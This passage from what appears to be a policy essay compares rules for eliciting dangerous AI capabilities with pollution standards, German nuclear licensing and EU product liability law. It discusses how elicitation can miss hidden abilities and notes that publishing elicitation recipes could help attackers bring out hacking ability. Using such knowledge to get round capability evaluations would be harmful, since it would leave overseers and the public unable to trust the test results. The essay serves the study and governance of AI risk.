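Rules for elicitation could treat cost the way the American floor does. Methods that leading evaluators already use would be compulsory whatever they cost, and a cost test would apply only to anything further. But the 12% rule doesn't transfer well, because the Code of Practice's safety rules probably cover only 5 to 15 companies. With fewer than 30 companies, the floor would be the average of the best five, and if there were only five, that would be the average of the whole industry.

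Beyond the floor, a regulator would have to compare the cost of another method with its expected benefit. If p is the chance that the method reveals a dangerous ability that the others missed, L is the harm that finding it would prevent, and c is the cost of trying it, the method is worth trying when:

p × L > c

Suppose another fine-tuning run costs $200,000 and finding a hidden ability would prevent $1 billion of harm. The run is worthwhile if its chance of finding the ability is above 0.02%. An engineer can estimate how much pollution another filter would remove, but evaluators have no reliable way to tell whether that chance is 1% or 0.001%. A cost test could rule out absurdly expensive methods, but in most cases its result would depend on a guess at the chance of success.

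### What a chimney shows and a model does not

The more serious difference is that regulators can measure emissions directly. If a plant installs every listed technique and still pollutes too much, instruments in the chimney will show it. An elicitation method is part of the measuring instrument, so when it fails, the model looks less capable than it is. Every developer could follow the document perfectly and still miss the same ability, and none of their results would show it.

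Pollution law has rules for cases where measurement is impractical. If EPA can't feasibly set or enforce a numerical limit for a hazardous pollutant, the U.S. Code lets it prescribe equipment, design or working practices instead. For coke ovens, Congress told EPA to regulate how operators clean the oven doors, where appropriate, alongside limits on the share of doors that leak. An operator can use a different method if it proves that the method reduces emissions at least as much as the prescribed one.

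An elicitation list would be a working-practice rule of this kind. Inspectors could check that it was followed, but they couldn't count the abilities it had missed the way they can count leaking oven doors. Proving that an alternative was equally good would also be harder, except on the reference model.

Both pollution systems also have a safeguard for when the best techniques are not enough. European authorities must impose additional measures if local environmental quality standards require them. In the US, EPA must reassess an industry within eight years of setting a hazardous-pollutant standard and tighten the standard if public health needs more protection. For a known, probable or possible carcinogen, the trigger is a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more for the most exposed person.

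Regulators can do this because they can estimate the remaining pollution. An AI regulator could require a larger safety margin for the most dangerous abilities, but it would have no comparable estimate of what the listed methods had missed.

Publishing the list could also help attackers, for instance by describing the best way to draw hacking ability out of a model. Pollution regulators rarely face this problem, since a description of a good chimney filter doesn't help anyone pollute. The danger is small for methods already public, and much greater for new fine-tuning recipes or expert demonstrations of dangerous tasks.

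A regulator could adopt a compromise modelled on the European rules on confidential business data. It could publish the expiry date, the general types of method and the score expected on the reference model, but give the detailed recipes only to developers and approved evaluators who had signed confidentiality agreements. Independent researchers would be less able to spot a weak recipe, so the people who wrote the list would have to find more of its gaps themselves. Secrecy would do little to protect open-weight models, because their users could keep looking for the same methods.

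## The state of scientific knowledge in nuclear licensing and product liability

Nuclear licensing and product liability have no dated document listing the best available techniques, as pollution regulation does, so an authority or a judge has to work out what people could have known on a given date. Courts have had to decide whether following common practice is a good enough excuse, whether knowledge held in one laboratory counts, and whether a maker's responsibility ends when it releases the product. The same questions arise in capability elicitation.

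### Three German formulas

German law uses three phrases to specify how advanced a technical precaution must be. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) compares them.

If a law refers to the "generally accepted rules of technology", authorities and courts only have to find out what most practitioners think. This is fairly easy, but the standard lags behind new developments. The "state of technology" can require newer measures, since it does not depend on general acceptance or confirmation in practice. But the facts are harder to establish because a court can't simply follow the majority. The "state of science and technology", which applies to nuclear plants, goes further and measures precautions against current scientific knowledge.

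Suppose evaluators are testing a model's hacking ability. Most developers use careful prompts and a public scaffold. A government institute has published a fine-tuning recipe that brings out more ability, but few others have tried it. Researchers have also given good reasons to think several models working together would do better still, but nobody has built such a system.

| Formula | What sets the standard | What the evaluators would have to do |
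|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | The majority view among practitioners | Use careful prompts and a public scaffold |
| State of technology | Advanced methods, even if most practitioners have not accepted them | Also fine-tune the model with the institute's recipe |
| State of science and technology | Current scientific knowledge | Also account for cooperating models, by building such a system or leaving a margin for it |

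English translations can hide these differences. The published translation of the Kalkar decision uses "state of the art" for the state of technology, while Germany's environment ministry uses it to translate the stricter nuclear standard. The EU's Code of Practice, which refers to the forefront of research, seems to fall between the two.

### The Kalkar reactor

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act required the operator to take every necessary precaution in light of existing science and technology, but it didn't list the precautions. The appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

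The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act, reasoning that fixed safety rules, even if anyone could write them, would hold back both technical progress and the protection of the public. An open standard offers a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" because the precautions it requires change as knowledge grows. The Court accepted some legal uncertainty where parliament would otherwise have to adopt impractical rules or none.

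The Court acknowledged that an open phrase only shifts the difficulty onto the authorities and courts that apply it. It thought the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep reassessing the risks and adjusting the precautions. But parliament had to make the basic decision to allow nuclear power, and might have to reconsider it after unexpected developments.

The same reasoning supports an open standard for elicitation. A law written in 2022 might have required step-by-step prompts and worked examples, but it is unlikely to have mentioned scaffolds that let a model work through 50 million tokens. However, the German system relies on an authority that decides what the standard requires before it licenses a plant. An AI developer in the EU must report to the AI Office before releasing one of the most advanced models but doesn't need a licence.

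The Court also accepted that no licensing authority can exclude future damage with absolute certainty, and it set no numerical limit for the remaining risk. It required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower still if the consequences would be more serious. The environment ministry (BMUV) page *Constitution and Laws* quotes the decision as allowing a licence only if current science and technology "practically ruled out" the danger. Any uncertainty beyond that point comes from the limits of human knowledge.

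German lawyers call this remainder *Restrisiko*, or residual risk. According to Rybski, the Court holds that every citizen has to accept it as part of living in a society. He notes that the concept is controversial but the Court has applied it consistently.

If an AI developer skips a published method to save a week, it can't fairly describe what that method would have found as residual risk, because the uncertainty comes from the developer's choice and not from the limits of human knowledge. The term would be fair for what could be found only with a method nobody could have foreseen. Even then, the developer would first have to rule out the danger for practical purposes, and a low score is rarely enough to do that.

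Under the Atomic Energy Act, a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable. AI developers mostly decide this for themselves.

A country can also stop accepting a residual risk. After the Fukushima disaster, Germany planned to close its last reactor by the end of 2022, and Kersten (2012) asked whether this would really end residual nuclear risk. In its *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the law that sped up the phase-out. A government could similarly order a developer to withdraw a hosted model, but the developer could not withdraw weights that had already been downloaded.

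### Undiscoverable defects and industry custom

Unlike licensing, which takes place before a plant runs, product liability applies after someone has been hurt. Under the EU's 1985 Directive 85/374/EEC, a producer has to pay for damage from a defective product even if the producer was not at fault. Article 7(e) makes an exception if the producer proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it put the product into circulation. Lawyers usually call this the development-risk defence.

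*Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), European Court of Justice case C-300/95, set out how strict the test is. The UK's version of the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this would excuse any producer that took its industry's standard precautions. The Court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would read the law that way, but it explained what a producer has to prove.

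The producer has to show that even the most advanced knowledge at the time would not have revealed the defect. Its industry's usual safety practices and what the producer itself knew are irrelevant. However, knowledge counts only if it was accessible.

Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, wrote that a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that nobody in its industry takes a precaution that existing knowledge makes possible. The English judgment *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001) quotes the passage.

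American courts had reached a similar conclusion about negligence much earlier. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to pick up the storm warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, so the courts have to decide what reasonable care requires.

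Common practice would therefore be a weak excuse for poor elicitation. If no developer let its models reason before answering, each would still be at fault, because the method is inexpensive and well known. *The T.J. Hooper* is harder to apply to an expensive or experimental method. A suitable radio was affordable and fairly reliable when the barges sank in 1928, while a new fine-tuning method may be expensive and work on only some models.

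### Methods known to one laboratory

Tesauro thought a risk was foreseeable if just one expert had said the product might be dangerous, even if all the others disagreed. But he also thought the information needed a realistic chance of reaching the producer.

Tesauro illustrated this by comparing a study that an American researcher publishes in an international English-language journal with similar findings that an academic in Manchuria publishes in Chinese, in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. He considered it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable for missing the second study.

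The judge in *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* found it unclear how far this "Manchuria exception" extends. He pointed out that Manchuria would be a bad example if the region were famous for the product. He thought a better example of inaccessible knowledge might be unpublished research that a company keeps inside its laboratory. These remarks aren't binding, because the decision did not depend on them.

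By these tests, an elicitation method that one university has published in English would count as known, even if nobody else used it, but a rival developer's secret scaffold would not. A method described only on a little-read Chinese forum might not have counted in 1997, but search engines and machine translation have probably made such methods accessible since.

The outcome is less clear if a developer keeps its own method secret and leaves it out of its safety tests. The defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, not on what the producer knew. Together with the judge's remark, this could let a developer argue that its own discovery was inaccessible. A court would probably resist such a perverse result, and the developer might still be liable for negligence under national law.

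New combinations of old methods are also hard to classify as known or unknown. The claimants in the blood case argued that knowledge "enables" a discovery if it merely gives people the opportunity to make it. On that reading, a method could count as known before anyone had combined its parts. Google's Naptime scaffold, for example, combined techniques that were already familiar when Meta published its low scores on security tests. A court would have to decide whether the combination was obvious or an invention, much as METR's evaluators have to decide whether a failure has an obvious fix.

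### Known risks that tests cannot find

The claimants in the blood case had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors and suppliers had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, and estimated the share in the UK at 1–3%. The suppliers argued that they had no way to tell which bags were infected. The claimants answered that a producer that knows about a general risk cannot use the defence, even if it can't find the defect in a particular item.

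The claimants won in *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Another* (2001). According to the case summary, a supplier is liable for a known defect even when existing knowledge provides no way to identify the affected products.

Germany's Federal Supreme Court had taken a similar view in 1995, in a case about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The factory used the latest technology and seven different inspections. But people had long known that reusable bottles of fizzy drinks could explode, so the defence failed.

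A court in Amsterdam disagreed in 1999. A patient had received blood containing HIV from a donor infected too recently for the test to detect it. The court found the blood defective but accepted the defence, because the supplier could not have detected the virus.

For elicitation, the result would depend heavily on how a court described the defect. Developers could never use the defence if the defect were that a model may have dangerous abilities that tests miss, because they have known about that for years. They might be able to use it if the defect were that one model can break into a certain kind of computer with a certain scaffold, since that may have been undiscoverable at release. The English and German judgments favour the broader description, so a developer might be liable even after the best elicitation possible. But a court might treat models differently, because those cases concerned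 a few faulty items among many sound ones, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights.

A claimant would also have to prove that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The blood judgment notes that nobody can complain about the obvious dangers of a knife. A developer might similarly argue that a useful programming model is inevitably good at finding software flaws.

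### Products that stay under the maker's control

Under the 1985 directive, courts judge a product by what people could have known when the producer put it into circulation. This suits a bottle, which the factory can't change after sale, but not software that the maker keeps updating. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) therefore extends the relevant period. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones.

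The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly covers software. In the pre-signature text, the explanatory recitals include software used through the cloud and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

The defence now refers to knowledge at release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. For a hosted model, control probably lasts until the developer shuts the model down.

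Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in February 2027. In August, researchers publish a scaffold that lets the model break into home computers. In November, a criminal uses the scaffold and destroys a family's photographs, a kind of loss the directive covers. Under the 1985 rule, the defence would depend on what anyone could have known in February. Under the new rule, what could be known in November also matters, because the developer still controlled the model then, and the scaffold had been public for three months. The developer probably could not use the defence, and the criminal's involvement would not reduce its liability to the family.

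Because of the word "or", a developer might argue that it only has to prove the defect was undiscoverable in February. The recital on this defence mentions only the period of control, which supports the stricter reading, but courts will have to decide.

A developer also can't escape liability by proving that a defect arose after release if its own software or a missing safety update caused the defect. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but it gives developers a financial reason to follow new elicitation methods, retest their models and add safeguards. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after release.

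Open-weight models are harder to classify. The directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity, but a company that gives away weights as part of its business may not qualify. The company can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone install it. If a court decided that the company had lost control once people downloaded the weights, the knowledge available at release would again be decisive. The duty would then be weakest for open-weight models, which outsiders can keep improving for years.

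The directive also affects what developers should record. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A good elicitation record could help a developer prove that a defect was undiscoverable, but it could also show that the team knew of a better method and didn't try it.

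### Excusable and safe

The blood supplier in the Amsterdam case had a valid defence, but the patient still received infected blood. Similarly, a developer may have done everything anyone could have expected on the day of release, and the model may still be dangerous.

Suppose ten developers each release a model after trying every accessible method, and each has a 5% chance of having missed a dangerous ability. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one model is dangerous is about 40%, although no developer did anything wrong. Conversely, a developer that tries only one prompt has been careless even if its model turns out to be harmless.

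Product liability deals mainly with who should bear the loss. The Commission's first proposal for the 1985 directive would have made producers pay even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Critics objected that insurance against such risks would be expensive and might discourage innovation. The Commission answered in 1979 that excluding these risks would leave consumers to bear "the risk of the unknown". The final directive gave producers a defence for undiscoverable defects but let member states remove it. Under the new directive, member states can keep existing exceptions to the defence or add new ones for specific types of product.

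A country's choice of liability rule does not change how dangerous a product is. Compensation can work reasonably well for an exploding bottle, because the victim is identifiable and the producer can insure itself. It works much less well for a catastrophe that costs more than the developer and its insurers could pay. A good excuse for the harm should therefore not settle whether a developer may release a model.

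The Kalkar test is better suited to a release decision, because it is based on whether current knowledge practically rules out the danger, and it requires more certainty when the possible harm is greater. An elicitation report could separately state which accessible methods the team had used by a given date and estimate the chance that someone else could bring the model over the threshold. A reviewer might agree that the team had tried every accessible method and still oppose the release because that chance was too high.
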